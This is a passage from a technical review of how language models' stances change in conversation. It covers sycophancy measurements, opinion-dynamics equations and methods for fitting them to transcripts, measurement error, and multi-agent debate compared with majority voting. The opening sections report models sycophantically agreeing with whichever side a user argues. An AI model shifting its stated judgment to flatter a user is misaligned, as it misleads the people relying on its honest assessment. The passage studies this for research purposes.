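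The clearest sign of sycophancy in their data is that many models ended up agreeing with whichever side the user argued. A language model has been trained on most of the familiar arguments about abortion or the death penalty, and should allow for the ones an advocate leaves out. One-sided reasons therefore don't excuse this agreement as they could for a listener who knew nothing about the topic.

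Myakala, Agrawal and Manche (2026), in *BeliefShift*, measure how differently models respond to evidence and pressure. They wrote or generated 2,400 histories of a user over 10 to 50 sessions and asked models to estimate the user's current beliefs. Their Evidence Sensitivity Index is the share of sessions with new evidence in which a model's estimate changes noticeably, minus the corresponding share for sessions that could push the user but contain no evidence. With access to earlier sessions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.63, GPT-4o 0.42 and Llama 3 8B 0.19.

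These figures concern estimates of what the user believes, so they do not measure p, the model's own stance. The same subtraction would work for p by comparing the movement after a new argument with the movement after a bare repetition.

The benchmark's other main finding is that GPT-4o followed real changes of mind best but resisted drift poorly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the reverse. The measure of drift is a weak basis for this trade-off because its formula multiplies the change in the model's estimate by the change in the user's actual belief. A model therefore gets a perfect score whenever the user's belief stays the same, however far the model's estimate moves.

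Tone is a further complication, because a response can become more receptive without changing its judgment. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) describe receptiveness as acknowledging the other person's view and looking for common ground while still disagreeing. They had GPT-5.6 Terra write more receptive versions of comments that told Reddit posters they were in the wrong. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, but the rewritten comments scored clearly higher on common measures of "social sycophancy", which are based on validation and positivity.

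A judge that infers a stance from concessions could make the same error. In a version of the abortion conversation where the user argued without asking for an opinion, Claude Opus 4.6 told the user "You've built a substantially strong argument" and said it would stop playing devil's advocate. Only the second remark sounds like a change of position. Asking the model for its own verdict afterwards, outside the conversation, would help show whether it had changed its position or only the way it responded to the user.

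Receptiveness may also be worth keeping. In an experiment by Isley and colleagues, 200 participants rated receptive versions of human comments 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale and thought the posters would be more likely to listen to them. Just telling models to be receptive could make them defer more. Having a model settle on its own judgment before asking it for a receptive reply avoided this.

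### When the user moves too

Real users can change their minds. Let the user have a peer weight p_u, let the model have p, and leave out stubbornness and default stances. The gap between them then shrinks to 1 - p - p_u times its size each round, and they meet at

(p_u·x(0) + p·u(0)) / (p + p_u)

The party that moves less has more influence on the outcome. If the model starts at -1 with p = 0.2 and the user starts at 1 with p_u = 0.02, they meet at 0.82, close to where the user began.

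Jiang, Guo and colleagues, in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, measured opinion change in both the person and the model. They recruited 266 people in the United States and assigned each person one of 50 controversial topics. Some debated GPT-4o for at least ten minutes, with the model instructed to argue against their opinion. A control group read a statement of the opposing view and could search the web. Everyone rated their opinion before and after, and the researchers put the ratings on a five-point scale.

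| Group | Average change, people | Average change, GPT-4o | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.75 | none | – | – |
| Standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 | 3.46 | 1.71 |
| Personalized chatbot | 0.93 | 1.48 | 3.54 | 1.65 |

The averages count changes in either direction. People in the control group changed by 0.75 points without talking to a chatbot, so the conversation added little, and the difference was not statistically significant. In 133 of the 166 conversations with a chatbot, the person and GPT-4o ended closer together without swapping positions. GPT-4o moved more in 89 of those, the person moved more in 36, and the two moved equally in eight. On average, GPT-4o moved toward neutral without crossing to the person's side. Assuming that the user's opinion never changes is therefore a reasonable approximation for conversations of this length.

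The personalized chatbot, which was given the participant's background, general opinions and written argument on the topic, moved further than the standard one. The researchers say that personalization amplified the shifts in both the chatbot and people, but people moved only about 0.06 points more, and neither chatbot's effect on people was distinguishable from zero.

It is less clear that the participants caused GPT-4o's movement. The researchers asked the model to rate its opinion only at the end, and used the stance assigned in the prompt as its starting point. GPT-4o always had to oppose the participant, so on any topic where the participant shared its default stance, returning to that default would look like yielding. The control group can't rule this out because its statement was not part of a conversation. Ruling it out would require having GPT-4o defend the same assigned views to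 a user with no opinion. Any movement left after subtracting the drift in those conversations could count toward p.

The participants' messages offer some evidence of influence. Emotional appeals, the participants' most common type of persuasion, preceded a change in GPT-4o's stance 40% of the time. One participant called the sale of location data "dystopian", and GPT-4o replied that it could feel intrusive and moved toward the participant's view. But without a comparable rate for messages that made no appeal, the 40% doesn't show how much the appeals added.

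The chance that a speaker changed stance fell with each turn of the conversation, by about 1.6 percentage points for people and 1.1 for GPT-4o. This decline would occur either if influence faded over time or if the influence weights stayed constant and opinions were near a resting point.

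## Estimating the parameters from transcripts

To estimate the weights in the common equation, a researcher scores every message and looks for the weights that best predict each stance from the stances before it. Take the neutral model from the previous section, whose stance moved from 0 to 0.1, 0.15 and 0.175 while its user stayed at 1. The weights should predict 0.1 from a current stance of 0, 0.15 from 0.1, and 0.175 from 0.15, each time with the user at 1 and a first stance of 0. The best weights are those with the smallest sum of squared errors,

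Σ [x(t+1) - a·x(t) - p·x̄(t) - s·x(0) - d·b]²

over every participant, round and conversation. This is a linear regression of the next stance on its possible sources, with the added constraints that no weight is negative and that the weights sum to 1.

A small positive weight is weak evidence of influence, because random error can produce one even when the true weight is zero. An unconstrained estimate of a zero weight would fall below zero about half the time. In those cases the constrained estimate is exactly zero, and otherwise it is a small positive number.

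For a group, He and colleagues estimate the whole influence matrix W along with each agent's susceptibility. The Friedkin-Johnsen equation contains only the product of the two, but they are easy to separate because each row of W sums to 1, as *Preserving Privacy of the Influence Structure in Friedkin-Johnsen Systems* (2020) points out. If an agent's fitted coefficients on the group's current stances are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, its susceptibility is their sum, 0.9. Dividing the coefficients by 0.9 gives its row of W.

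### Recovering the default stance

If a fitting problem is convex, any solution that small adjustments can't improve is the best one overall, so standard software solves it reliably. Squared error is convex when the prediction is linear in the unknowns, but the term d·b makes the prediction nonlinear because it multiplies two unknowns.

Probine and colleagues solve this by treating the product as a single unknown, c = d·b. Since b lies between -1 and 1, c must lie between -d and d. They prove that the new problem is convex and has the same minimum error as the original. Afterwards they recover the default stance by division:

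b = c/d

The distance parameter γ sits inside an exponential, so it has to be estimated differently. Probine and colleagues fixed γ, solved the convex problem for the other parameters, and repeated this over a range of γ values. When they also estimated a separate weight for every pair of connected agents, neither the convex problem alone nor this search over γ was enough, so they used a general solver from ten random starting points and two informed ones. This solver isn't guaranteed to find the best solution.

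Dividing by d gives an unreliable estimate of b when the pull is weak. Suppose c = 0.2 and d = 0.4, so b = c/d = 0.5. An error of 0.02 in d changes b only to 0.48 or 0.53. If instead c = 0.02 and d = 0.04, b is still 0.5, but an error of up to 0.02 in d can move it anywhere from 0.33 to 1.

The data also contain little information about b in this case. Moving b by δ from its best-fit value shifts every prediction by d·δ, which raises the average squared error by (d·δ)². In Probine and colleagues' fits for Gemma 3, changing b by 0.1 would raise the error by 11% on vaccines, where d was 0.37, but by only 0.3% on gun control, where d was 0.17 and the predictions were already less accurate. Gemma's default stance on gun control could therefore differ noticeably from the reported 0.40.

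*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* has the same difficulty with 42 diseases at once. The researchers divide to get 42 numbers for each agent. These may not form a valid probability distribution, so the researchers replace them with the nearest valid distribution. They acknowledge that this step adds its own bias, and they flag agents whose default weight is too small for the division to be reliable.

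Brockers and colleagues avoid the division with a Bayesian method. It starts by treating every default stance on the scale as equally likely, and the data then narrow the range. If the pull toward the default is close to zero, the range stays wide, as it should, because the data contain little information about the default stance. When they tested the method on simulated data with no pull, it estimated a strength near zero and left the default stance undetermined.

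### What one conversation cannot settle

Even perfect scores from a long conversation may not determine the weights. If the user's stance u never changes, then u, x(0) and b are all constants, and the common equation reduces to

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + k, where k = p·u + s·x(0) + d·b

A regression on this conversation can estimate only a and the intercept k. In the example, a = 0.5 and k = 0.1, and quite different sets of weights give those values:

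| p | s | d | b | Intercept with x(0) = 0 and u = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | -0.5 | 0.2 - 0.1 = 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 | none | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 | -1 | 0.3 - 0.2 = 0.1 |

The second row describes a stubborn model with no default stance, and the third describes a model with no stubbornness and an extreme default stance. Their conversations with this user would be identical in every round, so a longer conversation wouldn't help tell them apart.

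Changing the constants does help. Suppose the researcher runs three conversations:

| First stance x(0) | User's stance u | Intercept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0 | -1 | -0.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 |

The first two conversations differ only in the user's stance, and changing it by 2 changes the intercept by 0.4, so p = 0.2. The first and third differ only in the model's first stance, and changing it by 1 changes the intercept by 0.1, so s = 0.1. Since the weights sum to 1, d = 1 - 0.5 - 0.2 - 0.1 = 0.2. In the first conversation, the user contributes 0.2 to the intercept and the model's first stance contributes 0, which leaves d·b = -0.1, so b = -0.1/0.2 = -0.5.

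A fourth conversation, with x(0) = 1 and u = -1, can test the equation. Its intercept should be -0.2 + 0.1 - 0.1 = -0.2. If it isn't, the influences aren't additive, perhaps because users who contradict the model influence it less than users who agree with it.

An interlocutor who moves provides more information. Subtracting the equation for one round from the equation for the next removes the first stance and the default stance, because neither changes:

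x(t+1) - x(t) = a·(x(t) - x(t-1)) + p·(x̄(t) - x̄(t-1))

A single conversation can then determine both a and p, but it can't separate s from d·b. *Preserving Privacy* uses this subtraction to show that someone who observes a group's opinions can work out who influences whom. This requires the opinions to be "sufficiently excited", meaning that no participant's trajectory is a weighted combination of the others'.

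The group of three from the DeGroot example fails this condition almost at once. A started at 1, B at 0 and C at -0.5, and A gave half its weight to itself and half to B. From round 1 onward, B's stance is exactly halfway between A's and C's. A regression that uses only the stances from round 1 onward would therefore fit equally well if A gave 0.75 to itself, 0.25 to C and nothing to B. For example, 0.75(0.5) + 0.25(-0.25) = 0.3125, which is A's actual stance in round 2. These weights would suggest that C influences A, which never sees C's messages, and only the step from round 0 to round 1 rules them out.

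### Groups that agree and time steps of different lengths

*Learning hidden influences in large-scale dynamical social networks* (2020) points out that in the DeGroot model, once a group agrees completely, every average of its opinions is the same number, so any influence weights fit. Nearly all the information about influence therefore comes from the rounds before opinions converge. If two copies of a model agree after one exchange, the next four rounds add little information about how they influence each other.

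According to the same source, researchers who know only the first and final opinions can't fully recover the weights without knowing how susceptible each participant is, because the final opinions don't show how fast the group moved. The two-party formula has the same limitation, since halving p, s and d and adding the total amount removed to a doesn't change the resting point, (p·u + s·x(0) + d·b)/(p + s + d).

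The self-weight also depends on how often the researcher takes measurements. In the example, with the user fixed at 1, suppose a researcher scores only every second reply. Applying the equation twice gives

x(t+2) = 0.25·x(t) + 0.3·u + 0.15·x(0) + 0.3·b

so a has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25 and the other weights have each grown by half. The default stance, the resting point and the ratios between p, s and d have not changed.

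Probine and colleagues fitted self-weights between 0.60 and 0.70, but they treat the size of these weights as an artefact of the time scale. Their agents posted at random times, and the researchers carried forward the previous score of any agent that didn't post during a time step. If agents post at random times, once per step on average, about 37% will be silent in any given step and will look as if they had kept their opinions. Comparisons between studies should therefore use ratios such as p/(p + s + d) rather than p alone, unless every agent replies exactly once per time step.

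### How noise imitates a default stance

Scoring errors can produce a pull that doesn't exist. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences in stance. Suppose many models have different stances that never move, and the scores have a reliability of 0.8. A model with an unusually high score in one round probably owes part of it to a positive error, and since the next error is independent, its next score will on average be closer to the mean. The slope of a regression of the next score on the current one is

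covariance / variance = 0.8/1 = 0.8

The regression gives a self-weight of 0.8 and puts the remaining 0.2 on a constant equal to the average score. This looks like a default stance with d = 0.2, even though no model changed its mind.

Adding the first stance to the regression doesn't solve the problem, because the first and current scores are two noisy measurements of the same fixed stance, and the regression divides the weight between them. From the second round on, it gives a = 0.44, s = 0.44 and d = 0.11. The false default is smaller, but the regression now also produces a large false stubbornness. Random errors in the interlocutor's scores have a similar effect, because they lower the estimate of p and shift weight to the other terms.

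Reliability usually falls as a group converges, because the real differences between opinions shrink while the errors stay the same size. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.88 to 0.97 for their six-item questionnaire. Alpha estimates reliability from how closely the answers to different items agree. Suppose the scores have a reliability of 0.95 when their standard deviation is 0.47, as it was at the start of these discussions. If the standard deviation falls to 0.12 and the errors don't shrink, the reliability falls to about 0.23. Alpha also doesn't detect errors that affect all six answers in a round alike.

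*The sensitivity of the Deffuant model to measurement error* (2021) uses simulations to compare three kinds of measurement error. Binning, or rounding opinions into a few categories, did little harm to the model's predictions. Random noise caused prediction errors of up to 40%, and distortions of the scale caused errors of up to 80%. Ratings by a language model can have all three problems, since they are usually whole numbers, vary between runs and may exaggerate some opinions.

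Binning opinions into two categories can remove most of the information. If a judge records agreement only above 0.3, the neutral model in the example is never recorded as agreeing, and any other weights that keep its opinion below 0.3 would produce the same record. *Approximate Simulation-Based Verification of Compatibility of the Friedkin-Johnsen Model with Binary Observations* (2026) therefore studies which parameters are compatible with a sequence of yes-or-no observations.

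Comparing scores more than one round apart can show whether a pull is real. If stances never move and the reliability is 0.8, scores correlate at 0.8 whether they are one, two or three rounds apart. If the scores have no measurement error and a real pull gives a = 0.8, the correlations in a settled discussion are 0.8, 0.64 and 0.51. Psychologists and medical researchers use this difference to estimate the noise and the movement together. Schuurman, Houtveen and Hamaker (2015), in *Incorporating measurement error in n = 1 psychological autoregressive modeling*, compared two ways of doing this for a single person's data. A model that added independent noise to each observation performed better overall, and they recommend Bayesian fitting for short series. *Measurement error, time lag, unmeasured confounding*, a paper on clinical trials, separates a "true score" from its measurement using four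 measurements and the assumption that the error variance stays constant. A five-round conversation is just long enough for this method.

### Whether noise explains the reported default stances

Random noise can't explain the main result of Probine and colleagues, because it moves individual scores toward the mean without changing a group's average. Their groups' averages did move, which is why the equations without a default stance predicted them so poorly. Noise may still have inflated d, and therefore some of the differences in d between models and topics. It would be a more serious problem if the embedding scored the opening prompts differently from posts, a possibility discussed earlier, because that would move the average.

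Brockers and colleagues' results are also fairly reliable. They calculated stance from the model's answer probabilities, which removes the randomness of sampling a single answer, and started agents at every point on the scale. Further training also moved the default stance in the expected direction.

Random variation is a bigger problem for *Hidden Anchors*. Its agents reported probabilities at a sampling temperature of 0.7, so an agent with a settled opinion could still report a slightly different number each time. Suppose an agent's reports vary independently around a fixed value. After a report above that value, the next one will usually be lower, so the changes are partly predictable. An equation with b at the fixed value and d = 1 would explain half the variance in the changes, even in new discussions of the same case. The hidden-anchor equation explained 44% of the variance for Llama.

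Random variation would also often take opinions outside their starting range. Each discussion had three first answers and fifteen later ones. If all eighteen varied randomly around the same value, the highest answer would come after the first three in 15/18, or 83%, of discussions. This is consistent with the finding that all three models left the range by more than 0.02 in about three quarters of discussions.

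Variation of this kind is unlikely to fully explain the Llama results. It would give a default weight near 1, while the fitted weights averaged 0.34, and the rise from 0.60 to 0.93 in the COVID discussion looks too large and too consistent across agents to come from such variation alone. But it could account for part of the fit. Asking an agent for its probabilities several times in the same round, with the same context, would measure how much of the variation is random.

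### Measuring fit

A prediction error may be small only because opinions barely moved. Suppose stances across a set of conversations have a standard deviation of 0.5 but typically change by only 0.05 per round. Predicting no change then explains 1 - 0.05²/0.5² = 99% of the variance in stances, but none of the variance in how much they change.

*Hidden Anchors* therefore calculates R² on the changes. If Δ is the observed change, Δ̂ the predicted change and Δ̄ the average observed change, then

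R² = 1 - Σ(Δ - Δ̂)² / Σ(Δ - Δ̄)²

This measure is harder to inflate, although it can still reward an equation for predicting that random errors will reverse.

He and colleagues report the total squared error in sentiment scores instead. In the DeGroot condition, each discussion provides 95 predictions (19 changes for each of five agents), so the totals of 0.009 for DeepSeek V3 and 1.103 for Mistral Large correspond to typical errors of about 0.01 and 0.11. DeepSeek's error could be lower because its agents follow the averaging rule more closely, or because they agree early and then change little. Dividing each total by the variance of that group's changes would distinguish between these explanations.

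A fit measure should also penalise extra parameters, since they always reduce the error on the data used for fitting. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues use the Bayesian information criterion,

BIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + k·ln(n)

where n is the number of observations, RSS the sum of squared errors and k the number of parameters. Lower values are better. A discussion with ten agents and 20 rounds has 200 changes, so an extra parameter must reduce the squared error by about 2.6% to pay for itself. Their comparison also includes a "persistence" model in which opinions never change, and any useful equation should beat it.

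The equation with the best BIC can change with the topic and with the number of agents and rounds. For Claude Sonnet 5, a pull toward the two extremes was best in discussions of electric vehicle subsidies, but the Friedkin-Johnsen model was best for a four-day working week. For GPT-4.1, the Friedkin-Johnsen model was best in all five discussions, but when the researchers doubled the number of agents and rounds, a pull toward a common point was best in three of five. The choice of equation was less stable than the general pattern, in which GPT-4.1 agents stayed apart and other models' agents converged.

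Even a perfect equation can't predict random variation, so it helps to know the highest R² possible. Brockers and colleagues estimate this "noise ceiling" from repeated discussions. They group opinion changes that share the same topic and round and started from similar opinions. They then correlate each change with the average of the others in its group and square the correlation. An R² of 0.3 is poor if the ceiling is 0.9 but close to the best possible if the ceiling is 0.35.

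### Held-out tests and pooling

The most direct check on overfitting is to predict conversations not used in the fit. On the discussions used for fitting, the hidden-anchor equation explained 86% of the variance in changes for Llama, 64% for Qwen and 61% for gpt-oss. On new discussions, these figures fell to 44%, 8% and below zero, respectively.

The held-out data should consist of whole conversations. Replies in the same conversation share a prompt, an opening message and often the same arguments, so a model can predict a withheld reply partly from the other replies it was fitted to. Brockers and colleagues leave out single observations instead. This is a weaker test, but overfitting is less of a concern when fairly few parameters describe tens of thousands of changes.

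Probine and colleagues used held-out discussions to test whether each pair of agents needs its own weight or whether an agent can divide its peer weight equally among its neighbours. Individual weights reduced the training error for both combinations of model and topic tested. On the held-out discussions, they lowered the error in the average opinion from 0.207 to 0.192 for Gemma on vaccines but raised it from 0.249 to 0.310 for Llama on climate change. Equal weights are therefore safer, and they can also be applied to a different network.

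Hierarchical Bayesian models reduce overfitting by letting topics share information. Suppose the data for one topic give a peer weight of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.2, while peer weights across topics average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Weighting each number by the inverse of its squared uncertainty gives

(0.5/0.2² + 0.2/0.1²) / (1/0.2² + 1/0.1²) = 0.26

The topic's own data count for little because they are imprecise. With a standard error of 0.05, the estimate would be 0.44.

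Such estimates depend partly on the assumptions made before seeing the data. Brockers and colleagues refitted their model with tighter and looser assumptions, twice as many discussions, twice as many rounds and a reworded opinion question. The results changed only slightly, but the researchers ran these checks only on Llama. The estimates for Grok, whose opinions moved much less, could be more sensitive to such changes.

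### Changing one thing at a time

A held-out test can support an equation's predictions without showing what caused a change. If every user in a dataset argues for the side the model favours by default, p and d·b will be confounded in the held-out conversations too. An experiment avoids this by changing one source of influence and keeping the others fixed. Yang's coupling gain is measured this way for a neighbour's stated opinion. A researcher can also separate s from a by editing the transcript to change the model's first stance but not its most recent one.

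Estimating p often takes a modest number of conversations. After one reply, the model's average stance differs by 2p between conversations with users at 1 and those with users at -1. If stances under identical conditions have a standard deviation of 0.3, 18 conversations at each user position give an estimate of p with a standard error of 0.05.

Removing the other speakers measures how much agents' opinions would drift anyway, as in Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues' control without discussion. The standard deviation of Claude Sonnet 5 agents' opinions fell from 0.47 to about 0.27 without discussion but only to 0.36 with it, so discussion kept these agents further apart. Without the control, the fall to 0.36 would have looked like mild mutual persuasion. Discussion had the opposite effect on GPT-5.6 Sol agents, whose final standard deviation was 0.12 with discussion and about 0.28 without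 it.

In this control, agents neither read other agents' statements nor wrote their own. Arguing for a position may itself make an agent hold on to it, so a better comparison would have solo agents write statements that nobody else reads.

### Setting a parameter and recovering it

Researchers can test an estimation method by applying it to agents whose parameters they have chosen. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* sets each agent's κ, the amount of evidence behind its first belief, and then tries to recover κ from how the agents' stored beliefs changed.

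When an agent with belief x(t) hears a comment that expresses belief u, the program that stores the beliefs applies an exact Friedkin-Johnsen step:

x(t+1) = x(t) + (1/n)·(u - x(t)) + (0.3κ/n)·(x(0) - x(t)), where n = κ + 0.7m + 1

Here m is the evidence left over from earlier comments after discounting. It is zero before the first comment and approaches 3.33 as comments accumulate. The peer weight is p = 1/n and the stubbornness is s = 0.3κ/n. After many comments, an agent with κ = 16 has p = 0.05 and s = 0.25, so its first belief has a share of 0.25/(0.05 + 0.25), or 0.83, in its resting point.

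If Δ is the agent's change of belief, solving this equation for κ gives

κ = [(u - x(t)) - Δ·(0.7m + 1)] / [Δ - 0.3·(x(0) - x(t))]

For example, suppose an agent starts at 0.4, receives its first comment from a speaker at 0.8, and moves to 0.5. Then κ = (0.4 - 0.1)/0.1 = 3.

The researchers set u to the speaker's stored belief rather than the number the language model read from the comment. The program had already used the model's number in the update, so estimating from it would always return the correct κ. Using the stored belief tests whether the comment conveyed that belief accurately. If a speaker at 0.8 writes a comment that reads like 0.9, an agent with κ = 3 moves by 0.125 instead of 0.1, and the formula gives κ = 2.2. Exaggerated comments therefore make agents look easier to persuade than they are.

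The researchers set κ to seven values for each of four language models, producing 14,000 comments and 266,000 updates per model. They discarded updates in which the speaker's and listener's opinions were within 0.05 of each other, because a listener that already agrees barely moves, however stubborn it is. The table gives the median recovered value.

| κ as set | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.4 | Llama 4 Scout | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
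|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | -0.1 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| 8 | 5.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 7.0 |
| 16 | 12.1 | 12.6 | 14.8 | 14.0 |
| 32 | 25.3 | 26.2 | 30.0 | 28.7 |

The recovered values are in the correct order for every model, but all of them are too low. The error matters most for agents that are easy to persuade. For GPT-5.4 mini with κ = 1, the first belief's share in the resting point should be 0.23, but the recovered value implies 0.08. With κ = 16, the recovered value implies 0.78 instead of 0.83.

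Parameter recovery was much worse when the researchers turned off the discounting of old evidence for GPT-5.4 mini. The typical relative error rose from 0.49 to 1.41, and the share of usable updates fell from 76% to 12%. These agents had nearly reached consensus, which left little information for estimating their stubbornness.

Estimating stubbornness from an ordinary transcript is harder than in this test, where the researchers knew the form of the equation, the listener's exact belief before and after each comment, and the speaker's exact belief. Only κ was unknown, and the text could distort only one step. When a language model revises its own opinion, the researcher has to score every stance from text, and no equation is guaranteed to be right. The test shows that comments can carry enough information to rank agents by stubbornness, but it doesn't validate estimates of a language model's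 own stubbornness.

### A protocol for a new study

These steps combine the precautions above for a study of one language model talking with a scripted user or another model.

1. Choose several claims, include at least one about an invented subject, and run every discussion with both the claim and its negation. This separates a default stance on the topic from a tendency to agree.
2. Combine first stances on both sides of the issue with interlocutors on both sides. Measure the model's first stance before the conversation begins, because the model may not hold the one it was assigned. In some conversations, have the interlocutor change sides partway through.
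3. Run a matching control in which the model writes the same number of messages but hears from nobody.
4. Count one reply as one time step, and score each reply at least twice, independently. The correlation between the two sets of scores estimates their reliability. Have people who didn't design the study rate a sample as well.
5. Before fitting the real data, generate messages from known stances that follow known weights, score them in the same way, and check that the fit recovers those weights.
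6. Fit a "no change" rule, DeGroot's equation, the Friedkin-Johnsen equation and the version with a default stance to the same conversations. If the uncertainty range for d includes zero, don't report a value for b.
7. Test the fitted equations on whole conversations that the fit didn't use, including combinations of first stance and interlocutor that it never saw. Report R² on changes next to the noise ceiling.
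8. Estimate uncertainty by resampling whole conversations, and report p/(p + s + d) along with the separate weights and the full prompts.
9. Use the fitted weights to predict the result of a new intervention, such as restating the model's first answer before every reply, and write the prediction down before running it.

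## Convergence in multi-agent debate

In multi-agent debate the questions usually have a right answer, so researchers can check whether a group becomes more accurate as its members converge. The equations so far don't guarantee that it will, because a group that averages its members' opinions converges on a false claim as readily as on a true one.

### Agreement without improvement

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, describe debate with a counting model. Each agent holds a count for every possible answer, and its belief in an answer is that answer's share of its total count. A round has three steps:

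1. Each agent picks an answer at random, with probabilities equal to its beliefs.
2. Each agent reads the answers of the agents it can see.
3. For every answer it reads, it adds 1 to that answer's count.

Suppose an agent has a count of 2 for the right answer and 1 for a wrong answer, so its belief in the right answer is 2/3. It reads the answer of one peer with the same counts. The peer gives the right answer with probability 2/3, which raises the agent's belief to 3/4, and the wrong answer with probability 1/3, which lowers it to 1/2. The expected new belief is

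(2/3)(3/4) + (1/3)(1/2) = 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3

which is where the agent started.

The same holds for any counts. Let S be the agent's total count, p its belief in the right answer and n the number of answers it reads. If the agents it reads also have an average belief of p, it will read np right answers on average, so its expected new belief is

(p·S + n·p) / (S + n) = p

A random sequence like this, whose expected next value equals its present value, is called a martingale. A single debate can produce a gain or a loss, but these average out to zero over many debates.

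Agreement can still grow. Suppose three agents each start with counts of 2 and 1 and read all three answers, including their own.

| | Before debate | After one round |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given agent answers correctly | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Chance that two given agents agree | 0.556 | 0.593 |
| Chance that the majority is right | 0.741 | 0.724 |

The majority does slightly worse because voting works best when agents make their mistakes independently. After a round, all three have read the same answers, so wrong answers can mislead all of them at once. Choi and colleagues also prove that if the right answer is even slightly more likely than any other, the most common answer in a large enough group of independent agents is almost certainly right, even if each agent is usually wrong.

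Averaging over the random answers turns the counting model into a DeGroot model. An agent's expected new belief is a weighted average of its own belief, with weight S/(S + n), and the beliefs of the n agents it reads, with weight 1/(S + n) each. In the example with one peer, the peer's weight falls from 1/4 in the first round to 1/5 in the second because S grows from 3 to 4. If all agents read each other and have equal totals S, the group's expected average belief stays the same, even when the agents start with different beliefs. A DeGroot group with symmetric weights converges to its initial average, whereas a counting group's average drifts by chance in each debate and is unchanged only when averaged over many debates.

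The proof requires an agent's belief to match the average belief of those it reads, which can fail on a sparse network. Choi and colleagues consider three agents in a line, each with counts of 1 and 1, where only the agent at one end answers correctly. Their new beliefs are 1/2, 2/5 and 1/4. The middle agent's belief is above the three agents' average of 0.383, so its expected belief falls in the next round. But this doesn't give debate an advantage. If all agents start with the same belief, each agent's expected belief, calculated before anyone has answered, stays the same in every round, because averaging equal numbers doesn't change them.

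### Debate compared with a simple vote

Choi and colleagues tested five copies of a model on seven sets of questions, including arithmetic, medicine, logic and common sense. The vote in the table counts the agents' first answers, given before they read each other's, and the debate figures come from a vote after the last round.

| Method | Average accuracy, Qwen2.5 7B | Average accuracy, Llama 3.1 8B |
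|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Debate, 2 rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, 3 rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Debate, 5 rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Debate sometimes scored slightly higher on individual tasks, including medicine and common sense with Qwen. The two methods scored within about two points of each other with three GPT-4 agents and with the larger Qwen2.5 32B.

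Earlier studies reported that debate beats voting. Choi and colleagues attribute part of this advantage to how those studies extracted answers from the agents' text. When they used an earlier study's extraction rules on school maths problems, debate was 75.3% accurate and voting 67.0%. When they told agents to state the final answer in a fixed format, voting did better, at 94.0% to debate's 88.7%.

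The martingale result concerns the average agent, not the vote. The researchers tested it by tracking the agents' mean accuracy from round to round, which they describe as essentially flat. That description fits Qwen's accuracy on a sentence-completion task, which moved only from 79.0% in round 1 to 78.7% in round 5. It is harder to apply to formal logic, where accuracy fell from 49.4% to 40.5%.

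The largest change may have come before these measurements began. In the paper's notation, round 1 is the first revision, after agents have read each other's answers. If the accuracy figures follow that numbering, Qwen agents dropped from 81.4% accuracy on arithmetic when answering alone to 54.0% after one exchange. A martingale doesn't predict such a drop, so debate made the agents less accurate on this task.

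A flat average is also limited evidence for the martingale result, which rules out expected drift on each question separately. If every agent adopted the majority's answer, accuracy would rise to 100% on some questions and fall to 0% on others, but the average could stay level. Choi and colleagues came closer to testing for drift on each question by running the next round five times from the same starting point on formal logic. Mean accuracy after the round was within about two points of its earlier value in all six comparisons, but these figures are also averages over questions.

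The result also doesn't hold for every model. *When Debate Helps* (2026) reports that debates between Qwen2.5 3B agents look like a martingale and are only slightly more accurate than voting, while Qwen3 4B agents become more accurate over several rounds.

### What could make belief rise

The counting model treats a careful proof and a bare guess as one count each. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds a term for the agent's own critique of what it has read. If the critique splits its weight between the answers in proportion to the agent's current belief, expected belief doesn't change. If it gives the right answer a larger share, expected belief in that answer rises. In the example with counts of 2 and 1, suppose the critique adds 0.9 to the right answer and 0.1 to the wrong one. The expected belief after reading one peer is then (2 + 0.667 + 0.9)/5 = 0.71 instead of 0.67.

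Whether critiques lead agents to correct answers depends on the model and the questions. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, peers' reasoning moved GPT-4o agents away from correct answers slightly more often than toward them. *Learning from Self-Debate* therefore trains models to critique better.

According to *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026), Hu and colleagues modelled debate in 2025 as inference about a hidden concept behind the answers, and proved that it beats a majority vote under certain conditions. This result is more favourable to debate than the previous one, but the two proofs don't conflict, because they assume different update rules.

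Agents could also give more weight to confident peers. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, change the counting model so that an answer adds its stated confidence to the count instead of 1. Suppose that in the example the peer has a confidence of 1 when right and 0.5 when wrong. A right answer still raises the agent's belief to 3/4, but a wrong one now lowers it only to 2/3.5 = 0.57. The expected belief is

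(2/3)(0.75) + (1/3)(0.57) = 0.69

which is above the starting value of 0.67. Over many rounds, belief in the right answer drifts upward.

Zhu and colleagues state this as a theorem for any confidence that correlates with correctness, but their proof treats the average of a ratio as the ratio of two averages. The result can fail even if the peer is more confident in right answers on average. Suppose the peer's confidence is always 0.5 when it is wrong, and is 1 half the time and 0.05 the other half when it is right. Its average confidence in right answers is then higher, at 0.525, but the agent's expected belief falls slightly, from 0.667 to 0.665, because doubling an answer's weight less than doubles its effect on belief. With a single peer, the theorem holds if the peer is at least as confident in every right answer as in any wrong one.

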